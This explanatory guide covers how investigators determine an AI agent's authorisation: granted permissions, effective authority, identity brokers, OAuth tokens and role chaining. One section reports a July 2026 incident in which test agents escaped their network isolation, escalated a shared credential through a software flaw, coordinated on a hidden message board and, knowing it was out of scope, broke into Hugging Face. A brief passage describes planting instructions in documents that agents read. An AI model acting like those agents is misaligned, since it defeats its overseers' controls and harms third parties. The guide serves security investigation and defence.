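# How to determine what an AI agent was authorised to do: user permissions, identity brokers, vendor tokens and the ability to create artifacts

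## What it means to say an AI agent was authorised

In computing, authorisation is the decision whether an identity may perform a particular action on a particular resource. Computer systems have long made this decision for people and ordinary programs, and they now make it for AI agents too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out through a tool such as a command line or web browser, reads the result and chooses again, often with nobody watching each step.

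When an AI agent causes an incident, investigators ask what it was authorised to do. They would naturally check the permissions on the account it ran under, but even an accurate list of those can understate what the agent was able to do. The agent may also have been able to obtain other identities, use a key that gave access to a whole company's account with an outside vendor, or create a file that a system with more access later acted on. "Authorised" can also mean either that a system would let the agent do something or that somebody had agreed to it, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

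### An agent that reads a folder

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to summarise its invoices. The firm's IT manager creates an account called invoice-agent on the file server and lets that account read one folder, Invoices. The agent can open the files there but cannot change them or open the Payroll folder.

The account is a principal, an identity to which a system can grant permissions. Employees' accounts are also principals, as are service accounts, which belong to programs. To act as invoice-agent, the agent must prove that its requests come from that account by using a credential, such as a password, cryptographic key or token. A token is a string of characters that a system issues after checking an identity, and the holder can attach it to later requests. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. If the agent's token is one of these and it leaks, a stranger can read the firm's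 invoices, and the requests will look like the agent's own.

A role is a named bundle of permissions. The manager might define a role called Reader once and then assign it to twenty accounts. A token's scope is the limit on what it can do. An account may have the right to read and rename files while one of its tokens allows only reading. Scope can also mean the limits somebody set for a task, and a token's scope may be much wider than the task's.

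Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) draw a useful distinction between authentication and authorisation in their review of the field, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that party may do this particular thing. They note that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request. The two are especially likely to differ for agents because the user who asked for the work, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. To determine whether an action was authorised, one therefore needs to know not only which credential the agent used but also whose authority it was exercising, for what task, and who had passed that authority on.

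Surapani and colleagues describe delegation as a hierarchy in which legitimate authority starts with a human user, passes through the organisation that deploys the agent, and then reaches the agent and any sub-agents it starts. In a well-formed system, authority can only shrink as it passes down, so the invoice agent should never have more than the manager meant to give it.

### Five things the word can cover

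Suppose the firm discovers that its agent has read everyone's salary. Asking whether the agent was authorised to do that combines five things that an investigator needs to separate.

- Intended scope is what the people who deployed or instructed the agent meant it to do.
- A granted permission is an access right recorded for a principal in a system's own settings.
- Effective authority is everything the agent could bring about, directly or through other systems, with the credentials, services and creation rights available in the environment its deployers gave it, without defeating a control.
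- A found credential is a valid credential that belongs to someone else and that the agent obtained outside that environment.
- Exploited access is access that the agent gained by defeating a control or using a software vulnerability.

The invoice agent's intended scope is summarising invoices, and its granted permission is reading one folder. Neither covers salaries, but the agent could have reached salary data in several fundamentally different ways.

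If an accountant had saved the payroll system's password in a text file in Invoices, and the agent opened the file, as it had permission to do, and logged in, then the payroll system was within the agent's effective authority all along. If the agent instead came across a token while browsing the web, because an employee of the firm's payroll vendor had carelessly pasted it into a public forum, the token is a found credential. If the agent opened the Payroll folder by using a bug in the file server that let certain requests skip the permission check, that is exploited access.

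If the deploying organisation left a credential somewhere the agent had permission to read, the investigator counts it towards the agent's effective authority and marks it as unintended. The investigator separately counts any credential that belonged to someone else and that the agent found outside the environment.

Under the first half of this rule, the payroll password counts as authority even though nobody meant the agent to have it, because the firm had put it within reach. The agent could read the file with the permission the firm had granted, and the payroll system then worked as it would for anyone with the password. If the firm leaves the password out of its record of what it gave the agent, the record will omit access to an entire payroll system. The mark "unintended" shows that the firm gave this access by mistake.

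The second half is there for a practical reason. The firm never held the vendor employee's token, so it could not have listed it in an inventory beforehand and cannot revoke it now. Somebody else can revoke it and needs to be told, which is one reason the category matters when investigators later classify the agent's actions.

Web access and prompt instructions are borderline cases. If the firm gave the agent a browser, it seems better not to count the whole public web as part of the environment the firm gave it. The firm did not supply or control what strangers have posted, so a leaked token on a forum is still a found credential, even if the agent reached the forum by a permitted route. If the manager writes "do not open the text files" in the agent's prompt, that instruction limits the intended scope, but it is not a control in the relevant sense because nothing stops the agent from opening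 the files. An agent that disobeys such an instruction has left its intended scope but is still within its effective authority.

### Permission and authority

Computer scientists noticed long before AI agents that a program can do more than its list of permissions shows. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, adapts an earlier distinction by Bishop and Snyder between permission and authority. Permission determines what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, while authority covers all the effects it may cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

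In their example, Alice has permission to read /etc/passwd, a system file on Unix machines, and Bob does not. But Alice is allowed to send Bob messages, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob now has authority to read the file although the system's settings give him no permission on it, and neither of them has broken a rule. His authority depends both on the permissions that let Alice read the file and message him, and on Alice's behaviour. If she stops sending the text, Bob's authority ends even though no setting has changed.

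The invoice agent could be in Bob's position. Suppose the firm also runs a reporting bot that is allowed to read Payroll and answers questions from any internal account. The invoice agent has no permission on Payroll, but it can learn what Payroll contains by asking the bot.

Miller and Shapiro argue that an investigator can use permissions alone to rule out access, but not to confirm it. If no chain of permitted links connects Bob to the file, he cannot reach it. If there is a chain, he might be able to, depending on how the programs along it behave. Alice, for example, might forward text to everyone or refuse to forward this file. Miller and Shapiro call the limit based only on permissions an arrangement-only bound, and the tighter limit that also accounts for behaviour a partially behavioural bound. Computing a real agent's reach involves both, because the settings give a ceiling and knowledge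 of the connected systems lowers it.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), informally defined permission and authority. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), which Miller wrote with Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, proposed formal definitions and described the two notions as foundational to the analysis of object-capability programming, a style in which programs can affect only objects they hold references to.

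*Paradigm Regained* models systems in which data provides information but never access, so a program can't reach anything new just by reading a string of characters. Today's systems are harder to analyse in one respect, because a token is a string of characters that any person or program can act with once they have read it. A permission to read may therefore turn into a permission to write, delete or spend, and an agent's permissions may grow through anything it can read. The accountant's text file is an ordinary example.

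Effective authority is close to what Miller and Shapiro mean by authority. Both are limited to what the system's enforced rules allow and exclude access gained through bugs. They differ mostly in where they are applied. Miller and Shapiro analysed idealised systems of programs, while an investigator has to apply the idea to an environment with passwords, vendor accounts and shared services that no single person designed.

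### Power to act and permission to act

An agent isn't authorised to do something just because it can. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive mouse clicks and perhaps save a game. On the operating systems they describe, it runs with all of its user's authority. It could search the user's email and sell the interesting parts while "playing only within the rules of your system", even though the user didn't agree to that by installing a card game.

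An agent's effective authority is what it has the technical power to do, and its intended scope is what people agreed it could do. An act can fall well within one and far outside the other. A firm can use effective authority to work out how much it had put at risk and what it now needs to check, but not to show that an act was permitted. Confusing the two leads to two bad inferences. One is that the firm must have authorised the agent to read the salaries because the agent was able to read them. The other, which is more tempting for the firm, is that the agent could not have read the salaries because nobody authorised it to.

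### The confused deputy

An agent's indirect access often comes through a program that has more permissions than the agent does. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how this goes wrong. It tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file for the compiler to write optional debugging output to. Tymshare's engineers also wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so they had the compiler write to a statistics file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a special right, the "home files license", to write files in its own directory.

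The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds it surprisingly hard to say who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output did what it should. Checking for the directory name would not have helped, since the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some customers might have had good reason to write there. Checking for BILL would have protected only one of several sensitive files. He concludes that the code had been correct and that "it became wrong when we added home files license". Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority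 from two sources, its customer and its licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file.

Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities. That made the system more complicated, and some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer would then give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for writing to it.

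Miller and Shapiro find the same contrast in two Unix commands. The copy command, cp, receives the names of two files, so it needs the user's power to open any file the user might name. The command cat, when the user redirects its input and output, receives two files that the shell has already opened, so it needs no other access to files for that job. Like cp, an agent that runs under its user's own account has the user's power to open files.

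Surapani and colleagues argue that agents bring Hardy's problem back. An agent can occupy either position in his story. It can be the deputy if somebody plants an instruction in a document and the agent reads and follows it, using permissions that its user gave it for other purposes. It can also be the customer who supplies an awkward file name. In that case, the agent hands an ordinary-looking request or file to a service, which acts on it with permissions that the agent lacks.

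It is not always obvious how to count the second kind of case. In Hardy's story, the customer did not defeat any control and the operating system applied its rules correctly, so the customer had effective authority to destroy the billing records. If a service instead mishandles the request because of a vulnerability in its software, the result is exploited access. Investigators may reasonably disagree about whether a behaviour is a vulnerability or an unwise design, and they should record any such disagreement along with the count.

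### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The most fully documented incident of this kind began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but from 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they got around that restriction through flaws in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, using leaked user credentials and flaws in its systems. They ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers, gained administrator-equivalent access to a cluster of its machines, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*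 (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They examined the agents' transcripts on OpenAI's premises and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked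 Hugging Face* reported, but no court has yet tested the allegations.

There is little doubt about the intended scope. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that each agent should attack its target only through one specified vulnerability, and the agents' own reasoning shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope. Agents on the message board also received assignments from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. That might help explain their behaviour, but it does not widen the intended scope, because only the people who deployed or instructed the agents could set it.

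Agents in OpenAI's own environment used both effective authority and exploited access. OpenAI had given them a shared Artifactory credential so that they could install packages. In May, agents used it to leave notes for one another, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI states that they did this "without exploiting a vulnerability". Wijk and colleagues similarly report that posting to a different board in July took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Posting to either board was therefore within the agents' effective authority, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 26 June, however, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into administrator access. That access counts as exploited because the agents needed a vulnerability to get it, even though OpenAI had given them the credential they started from.

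The agents had no rightful grant of access inside Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no power to give them one and Hugging Face had not done so. They relied on access they found or exploited. On 10 July, an agent found user credentials in a public dataset. These were valid and carried write access, so a successful login is weak evidence of authorisation. In a clearer case from May, an agent in a training run, with web access provided by OpenAI, used a publicly exposed Hugging Face user token to look for a file. It did not need to exploit a vulnerability, but the token belonged to somebody else.

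The step from user accounts to production systems looks much like Hardy's story. An agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face worker to open a file stored locally on the worker and return the contents, including production credentials. The worker had permission to read that file, but the agent did not. OpenAI counts the weakness among the vulnerabilities the agents discovered, so this step was exploited access. The production credentials need two labels: found credentials, because they belonged to Hugging Face and the agents obtained them outside their own environment, and exploited access, because the agents exploited a flaw to get them.

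Some agents requested access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face through the ordinary procedure, and Wijk and colleagues report that a few of the requests succeeded. These approvals probably did not authorise the agents. OpenAI told the investigators that it had not observed any agent successfully creating an account, so the approvals most likely went to accounts that belonged to other people. Whoever approved such a request gave permission to the account's owner, not to an agent using the owner's leaked token.

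## Identify the accounts the agent acted under and what each was granted

The investigator first identifies which accounts the agent used and what each account's settings allowed it to do at the time. An agent reaches other identities and services through the accounts it already has, so if this list omits an account, the later steps will miss whatever the agent could reach through it.

### Fix the time window and the agent instance

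Suppose the firm with the invoice agent learns on 10 June that somebody opened a confidential contract at 13:20 on 3 June, and it suspects the agent. The investigator should start the time window when the agent's run began, because a token the agent collected at 09:00 may have let it in at 13:20. The window should extend past the point when the agent stops, until the last token has expired or been revoked and the last queued job has finished. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a sub-agent can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and that a queued message can outlast the approval behind it.

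The investigator also needs to know which instance of the agent was involved. On 3 June the firm may have had one instance of invoice-agent working for an employee called Dana, another for her colleague Omar and a third running on a nightly schedule. CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* suggests defining an instance as an ongoing task or session instead of a running process, because the agent has to keep its context across many interactions. This definition suits an investigation because people give instructions and permissions to a task, and rarely to a process.

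For each instance, the investigator lists every principal it acted as. The delegation hierarchy that Surapani and colleagues describe can serve as a checklist. Its bottom layer is the tools the agent calls, which are easy to miss. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which the agent calls an MCP server, which makes its own request to the final service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that MCP had not fully standardised how the server proves its identity for this second request, and that developers often built their own method. The invoice agent might reach the MCP server as Dana, while the server logs in to the contracts database under its own account.

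The investigator should list both accounts and record who holds each credential. If the agent holds a credential, it can use it for anything the credential permits. If the tool holds it, the agent can use it only through the requests the tool allows.

Few organisations have this list ready. Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) found that 21% keep a real-time inventory of their active agents.

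### Recover the permissions as they stood then

People often change permissions, and they are especially likely to remove some after an incident, so the settings on the day of the investigation may show fewer permissions than the agent had when it acted.

Suppose that on 10 June, a week after an incident on 3 June, the file server shows that invoice-agent can read Invoices and belongs to no groups. The server's log of setting changes has two entries dated after the incident. The manager removed invoice-agent from the Finance group on 4 June and removed Finance's permission to read the Contracts folder on 5 June. The investigator works backwards from the current settings, first giving Finance back its access to Contracts and then putting invoice-agent back into Finance. This shows that the agent could read Contracts on 3 June. An investigator who reversed only the change to the agent's own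 account and then checked Finance's current permissions would wrongly conclude that it couldn't.

This method depends on a complete change log. If the firm has a saved copy of the settings from before 3 June, the investigator can check the result by applying the logged changes to that copy and comparing the permissions. If neither the log nor a saved copy goes back far enough, the investigator should list the access as "possible", because leaving it out would treat missing records as evidence that the agent had no access.

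Group memberships and inherited roles can widen an agent's access without any change to the agent's own entry. In an example from Microsoft's *permissions overview*, an application acts for a user called Tom under the Files.Read.All permission. It can read files Tom owns, files colleagues have shared with him directly or through a group, and files he can reach through an administrative role. Adding Tom to a group can therefore widen the application's access the same day. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Understanding How Graph Permissions for Groups Work* (2026) explains that Group.Read.All similarly gives an application access to the contents of any group the signed-in user belongs to.

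These routes are hard to trace by hand in a large organisation. Quarkslab, a security firm, built a tool that computes effective permissions in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, and displays the paths by which they are inherited. *Auditing application permissions in Microsoft Entra ID* (Quarkslab, 2026) describes the pitfalls of this work. Such a tool, run on live settings, shows the permissions for the day of the run, so the investigator still has to do the rollback first.

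What an account can do also depends on explicit denials and on policies attached to the resources themselves, and systems differ in how they combine these. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, when the agent's account and the resource are in the same organisation's AWS account, permission from either one's policy is normally enough, but an explicit denial in either overrides any permission. If the agent's account has a permissions boundary, which is a ceiling on what it can do, both the boundary and the account's own policy must allow an action. There are exceptions for some types of principal, where a resource's policy can allow access even if the principal's own policy or boundary neither allows nor denies it, and for encryption keys and roles, whose own policies must explicitly allow a principal.

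Let I be what the account's policy allows, B what the boundary allows, R what resource policies allow and D what is explicitly denied. A principal that falls under the first exception has the permissions ((I ∩ B) ∪ R) minus D. Suppose I covers Invoices, Contracts and Payroll, B covers Invoices and Contracts, the Archive store's policy admits the account, and an explicit denial covers Contracts. The account can then reach Invoices and Archive. An investigator who read only the account's own policy would wrongly include Contracts and Payroll and miss Archive.

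Some permissions also apply only under certain conditions, such as when a request comes from the office network or arrives during working hours. The investigator therefore needs the facts of each request as well as the text of the rule. A user's approval during the run is another condition. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the user had delegated, so an agent's permissions may be wider at 13:20 than at 13:10. An approval is better evidence of what the agent was permitted to do than of what the user wanted. South expects users to face thousands of approval requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex.

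### Four identity arrangements

Dana can ask the agent to summarise an invoice under four arrangements. The arrangement determines the limits on the agent and the names that appear in the log.

| Arrangement | What limits the agent's permissions | What the file server's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Dana's session | Dana's own permissions | Dana |
| The agent acts on Dana's behalf with a token naming both | What Dana and the agent may both do, if the system checks both | Dana, with the agent as actor, if the server records that field |
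| The agent has its own identity | The permissions of that identity | The agent, and often nothing about Dana |
| The agent shares a service account | Everything the account has been given for any of its uses | The service account |

When the agent works inside Dana's session, the server cannot distinguish the agent's actions from hers. South says that agents often work this way and that this creates accountability gaps. To separate the actions, the investigator needs the agent's record of its tool calls or an outside fact, such as Dana being on a plane at 13:20.

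Microsoft's delegated permissions, for example, let an application act on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* explains that a call succeeds only if both the application and the signed-in user are authorised to make it. An administrator might let an application update every profile in the organisation, but a person using it still cannot change a colleague's profile unless they have the right to do so themselves.

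A permission with the same name can give broader access when the application holds it under its own identity. When Files.Read.All is delegated, the application can read only Tom's files. When an administrator grants it to the application itself, the application can read any file in the organisation, as Microsoft's *permissions overview* explains in its section on application permissions. If an investigator records "Files.Read.All" without noting which kind it is, the record doesn't show whose files the application could read.

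An agent that acts under its own identity leaves a clear record of what it did, but not necessarily of whom it acted for. According to CrowdStrike, the common format for access tokens has no place for the user when a system issues the token to the agent. CrowdStrike gives the example of an agent that handles human-resources cases and has general permission to read salary data. The agent should read an employee's salary only while working on that employee's case, but its permissions don't impose that limit. The investigator will have to recover this part of the intended scope from the case records.

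A shared service account tends to gain permissions over time. If the account was once given access to Payroll for a backup script, an agent that uses the same account has that access too. In the July 2026 case, OpenAI similarly gave its agents a shared credential for installing packages. With a log that recorded only that credential, an investigator could not have told one agent from another.

An agent may switch between arrangements during one task. South describes agents that alternate between working independently and acting for a user, so the investigator has to establish the arrangement for each action rather than once for the whole run.

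### How common each arrangement is

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry association, ran in January 2026. Asked how their organisation typically represents an agent's identity when it acts, 52% named an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a running program), 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity, while 12% were unsure.

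These answers add up to 174%, so many respondents must have chosen more than one. The 43% and 31% whose agents borrow an identity may therefore overlap, and the share of organisations that gave at least one of those two answers is between 43% and 74%. The survey also counted organisations, not agents, and a workload identity may well be distinct to one agent. The report's heading that most agents "do not operate as distinct identities" is therefore stronger than its numbers support.

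On a separate question about how organisations determine an agent's access, 25% of respondents named predefined rules or automation logic, 23% the permissions of the person making the request, 18% the agent's own permissions and 11% a shared or generic account. All the answers, including those not listed here, total 97%, which suggests that each respondent picked one. Many organisations may have a shared account somewhere while comparatively few rely on one as their main method, but this is a guess because the two questions differ.

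Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, commissioned and financed the survey and helped to write the questionnaire. The Alliance did the analysis. Aembit benefits from the finding that agents lack proper identities, though the finding may still be true. A more basic worry is that the Alliance does not explain in its methodology how it selected respondents. Even with a random sample of 228, the 43% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

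The figures on tracing also need careful reading. According to Baron's summary, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish between human and agent activity, but in the detailed results they could not do so "very clearly", which is a weaker claim. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them. Strata reports that in another survey by the Alliance, 28% could trace actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The words "all environments" may explain much of that gap. An investigator can conclude that one organisation often has several arrangements side by side, and should not assume which one applied.

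### What a token says about who acted

When an agent acts on a user's behalf, its token may record that it is doing so. Most such tokens follow OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application obtain limited access without the user's password. One of these standards, RFC 8693, defines how a program can exchange one token for another. The services that perform these exchanges can give an agent further identities, as the next section explains.

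Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the text of that standard, distinguish two relationships. In impersonation, one principal receives another's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from it there. In delegation, the principal keeps its own identity, and everyone can see that it represents somebody else. A delegation token for the invoice agent might contain these fields, which the standard calls claims:

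```json
{
  "iss": "firm-login",
  "aud": "file-server",
  "exp": 1780495200,
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The first claim names the issuer, and the second names the service that should accept the token. The expiry time, counted in seconds from the start of 1970, is 14:00 UTC on 3 June 2026. The subject claim, `sub`, names the person whose authority the token represents, here Dana. The actor claim, `act`, names the agent as the party using that authority. Without the last line, `client_id` would still name the application that requested the token, but the token would no longer show that the agent was acting for Dana.

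Whether a token names an actor depends on the server that issued it, so a missing `act` claim is poor evidence that the user acted in person. A related claim, `may_act`, names a party that is allowed to become the actor. This helps establish an agent's authority because it shows that the agent could have obtained a token naming it as the actor, but it does not show that the agent did so.

If the agent passes work to a second agent, the new token can record the chain of actors, with the current one outermost and the earliest nested most deeply. Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are there for information only and that a service must not consider them when it decides on access. An investigator can therefore use the nested names to trace the delegation, but not to establish limits on what the later agent could do. If the first agent had few permissions, a later token is similarly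 restricted only if the server that issued it made it so.

An investigator also has to read scopes together with services. When a client requests several scopes at several services, Jones and colleagues treat the request as covering every combination, so two scopes at three services make six rights. Someone who wanted to read from all three services but write to only one could get permission to write to all three.

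Neither `client_id` nor `act` in the sample shows whether the request came from the session working for Dana or from another session of invoice-agent. A client identifier names a registered application, and *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that an agent platform typically registers once and runs many instances under that identifier. In an example from McGuinness's *client instances are actors not new clients*, an instance of planner-agent steals customer records with a valid token and valid delegation from a user, Alice. The company can see that planner-agent acted for Alice, but not which instance did it or whether that instance had started a compromised sub-agent. It therefore does not know whether to cut off one instance or disable the whole application.

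McGuinness proposes a separate claim for this purpose, `agent_instance_id`, which would stay the same for an instance's lifetime even if its cryptographic keys changed. The proposal is an individual draft from July 2026, not a standard. An earlier draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), observes that existing specifications do not represent the actor consistently across kinds of token. The IETF's expired draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* would have named the specific agent when asking for the user's consent.

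For now, investigators have to connect a token to an instance by other means. Many tokens carry a unique identifier, and if the agent platform recorded which session requested which token, investigators can match that record with the file server's log. If Dana's and Omar's sessions shared a token, the identifier can't distinguish them, and investigators may have only the timing or content of the requests to go on. They assess how far to trust these logs later in the reconstruction.

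### When permissions intersect and when they add up

Identity vendors often describe an agent's permissions as an overlap. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) says they should be the overlap of what the agent, the user and the resource each allow. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes its own delegated permissions as the overlap between the user's and the application's. An investigator can treat the user's permissions as the upper limit of the agent's access only where the systems involved check each set of permissions.

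For example, suppose a file server has ten numbered folders. Dana may read folders 1 to 6, the agent's own account may read folders 5 to 10, and the server shares only folders 2 to 9 over the network. The permissions under each arrangement are as follows.

| How the system checks the request | Folders the agent can read | Number |
|---|---|---|
| It checks Dana, the agent and the server's own limit together | 5 and 6 | 2 |
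| It checks only the agent and the server's own limit | 5 to 9 | 5 |
| The agent holds Dana's credential and its own, and uses them separately | 2 to 9 | 8 |

Okta tested a case similar to the second row. It set up a finance server with permissions to read one's own salary, read all salaries and change salaries, then had an agent request combinations of these for three users. When Okta registered the agent as an ordinary service application and used token exchange, the agent got a token to read all salaries on behalf of Charlie, an engineer entitled to read only his own. It could also get tokens to change salaries for Charlie and for Alice, a planner entitled only to read. When Okta gave the agent its own identity and used a different protocol, the system refused all three requests. The control was a finance chief entitled to every permission, who was granted them all under both set-ups.

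Okta sells the product that did well in the test, and it helped write the protocol that product uses, so its broader claim that service applications are the wrong model for agents deserves some caution. The standard leaves the decision to issue a token to the server's policy, and a server with a stricter policy could have refused Charlie's request during the exchange. Charlie was also still the subject of the excessive token, so a salary service that checked his own entitlement before answering could have refused the agent, even though Okta treats the token as enough to read the payroll. The test is still a useful counterexample because the system issued a token for acting on a user's behalf that carried more access than the user had, without anyone having to break anything.

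In the third row, every check works correctly. The server opens Dana's folders when it receives Dana's credential, and the agent's folders when it receives the agent's. No single request exceeds anyone's permissions, but the agent can reach everything in either set, within the server's own limit. If U is the user's permissions, A the agent's and R the resource's limit, the intersection is U ∩ A ∩ R, but the agent's actual reach is (U ∪ A) ∩ R. This is the usual situation for an agent that runs on somebody's laptop and can use both its own service account and the user's browser session.

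A denial is also much less conclusive when the agent can act under more than one account. Suppose the manager explicitly denies folder 6 to the agent's account. The denial overrides every permission that account has, but the agent can still open folder 6 as Dana. To rule out access to a folder, the investigator has to confirm that it was blocked for every principal on the list throughout the window.

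Even the union of the accounts' permissions can understate what the agent could do, because the agent can combine different kinds of permission. Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. If Dana's credential lets the agent read folder 3, and the agent's own account can write to a folder that outside contractors read, the agent can copy a file from one to the other, even though neither account could do so alone. The investigator should therefore record each credential separately, with its read and write permissions and the dates on which they applied, rather than merge them into a single list of folders.

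## Trace what identity brokers would issue to the agent

An agent can often use more accounts than the ones it starts with, because many organisations run identity brokers. An identity broker accepts one proof of identity, then either issues a different credential or connects using one. If the agent could call a broker, the investigator needs to work out every identity the broker would have given it, including any the agent never requested.

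### How a broker exchanges one identity for another

Single sign-on is a familiar example. When Dana opens the firm's expenses site, the site sends her browser to the firm's login service, where she enters a password and a code from her phone. The login service checks that its rules let her use the site and returns a signed statement that she is Dana. The site checks the signature and starts a session. If another company runs the site and has agreed to rely on the firm's login service, the arrangement is called federation.

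An agent that works in Dana's browser after she has logged in can usually enter every site that accepts the login, without another password or code. Some sites create an account the first time a user arrives, so the investigator should work from the login service's list of connected sites rather than the accounts Dana already has.

Other brokers also check the caller's identity and apply a rule, but they return different things. A cloud provider, for example, can let a program take on a role. The program proves that it is invoice-agent, the provider checks whether the role's rules admit invoice-agent, and the program receives temporary credentials with the role's permissions. It keeps its old credentials, so it can use both sets of permissions.

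A credential vault stores passwords and keys and releases them to the callers its rules allow. Some vaults create a temporary database account for each request. Others release a stored password, which keeps working until somebody changes it, even if the firm later removes the caller from the vault's rules.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines (a cluster), issues its own tokens. It runs programs in units called pods and by default gives each pod a token for a service account. A caller with the right permission can also name a service account and request a new token for it.

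Large organisations may have dozens of clusters and put an access broker in front of them so that people sign in once. Teleport's *Configure Trusted Clusters* describes one such broker. A user signs in to a central cluster and receives a signed certificate that lists the user's roles. When the user connects to another cluster, that cluster checks the signature and expiry date, translates the user's central role into one of its own, and checks whether the local role allows the requested login. A role with modest permissions at the centre may translate to a powerful one elsewhere, so an investigator needs the translation rules of every cluster behind the broker.

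Some access brokers open the connection themselves and pass the agent's requests along it, without giving the agent a credential. The agent has nothing to copy or keep after the connection closes, but it can do whatever the broker lets through while the connection is open. The investigator still counts this access towards the agent's effective authority and notes that it depended on the broker keeping the connection open.

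### Work outward from each account

For each account on the list, the investigator looks up which identities each broker would have issued to it during the time window, on what conditions and for how long, and whether the agent could exchange the result for something else. The investigator then does the same for every new identity and stops when a pass adds none. Suppose the firm's brokers have these rules:

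| Caller | What the broker issues | Condition | Lifetime | Can the agent exchange it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice-agent | The role report-writer | The request comes from the firm's network | 1 hour | Yes |
| invoice-agent | The password to a shared mailbox | None | Until somebody changes it | No |
| report-writer | The role backup-job | The request includes a ticket number | 1 hour | Yes |
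| backup-job | A token for the payroll database | None | 15 minutes | No |
| backup-job | The role report-writer | None | 1 hour | Yes |

Payroll appears only on the third pass because the agent reaches it through role chaining, which means taking on one role and using it to take on another. Nobody gave invoice-agent access to payroll, and searching the payroll database's settings for "invoice-agent" would find nothing.

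The investigator has to check how the broker enforces each condition. If the broker compares the ticket number with a list of open tickets, the agent needs the number of an open ticket. If the broker only checks that the field isn't empty, the agent can enter any number, so the condition helps the firm keep records but doesn't limit the agent. If a person has to approve the request, the agent can't obtain the identity alone, and the investigator should list that identity separately and find out whether anybody approved the request.

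Although report-writer is already on the list, the last row of the table changes how long the agent can keep going. Suppose the agent's original token expires at 14:00 and the broker starts a fresh hour each time the agent changes identity. At 13:50 the agent becomes report-writer until 14:50, at 14:40 it becomes backup-job until 15:40, and at 15:30 it becomes report-writer again until 16:30. The agent can continue like this indefinitely on credentials that each last an hour. If the firm revokes only the original token, the later credentials keep working.

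Automatic renewal has a similar effect. NVIDIA's *DPUServiceCredentialRequest* documents a feature of its software for managing data processing units, which handle work such as a server's networking. An operator creates a request that names a service account in another cluster and sets a token lifetime, such as one hour. The software creates the account, obtains a token, stores it as a secret and requests a new one after 80% of the lifetime, or 48 minutes in this example. An agent that can read the secret will always find a working token there. The investigator should therefore record how long the agent could have kept obtaining tokens as well as how long each one lasted.

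### Permissions that lead to other identities

The right to request a token is a permission, and it belongs on the inventory with the permissions of every account whose tokens the agent can request. Suppose invoice-agent may read Invoices and request tokens for backup-job. The agent then also has all of backup-job's permissions, and whatever backup-job can obtain from other brokers.

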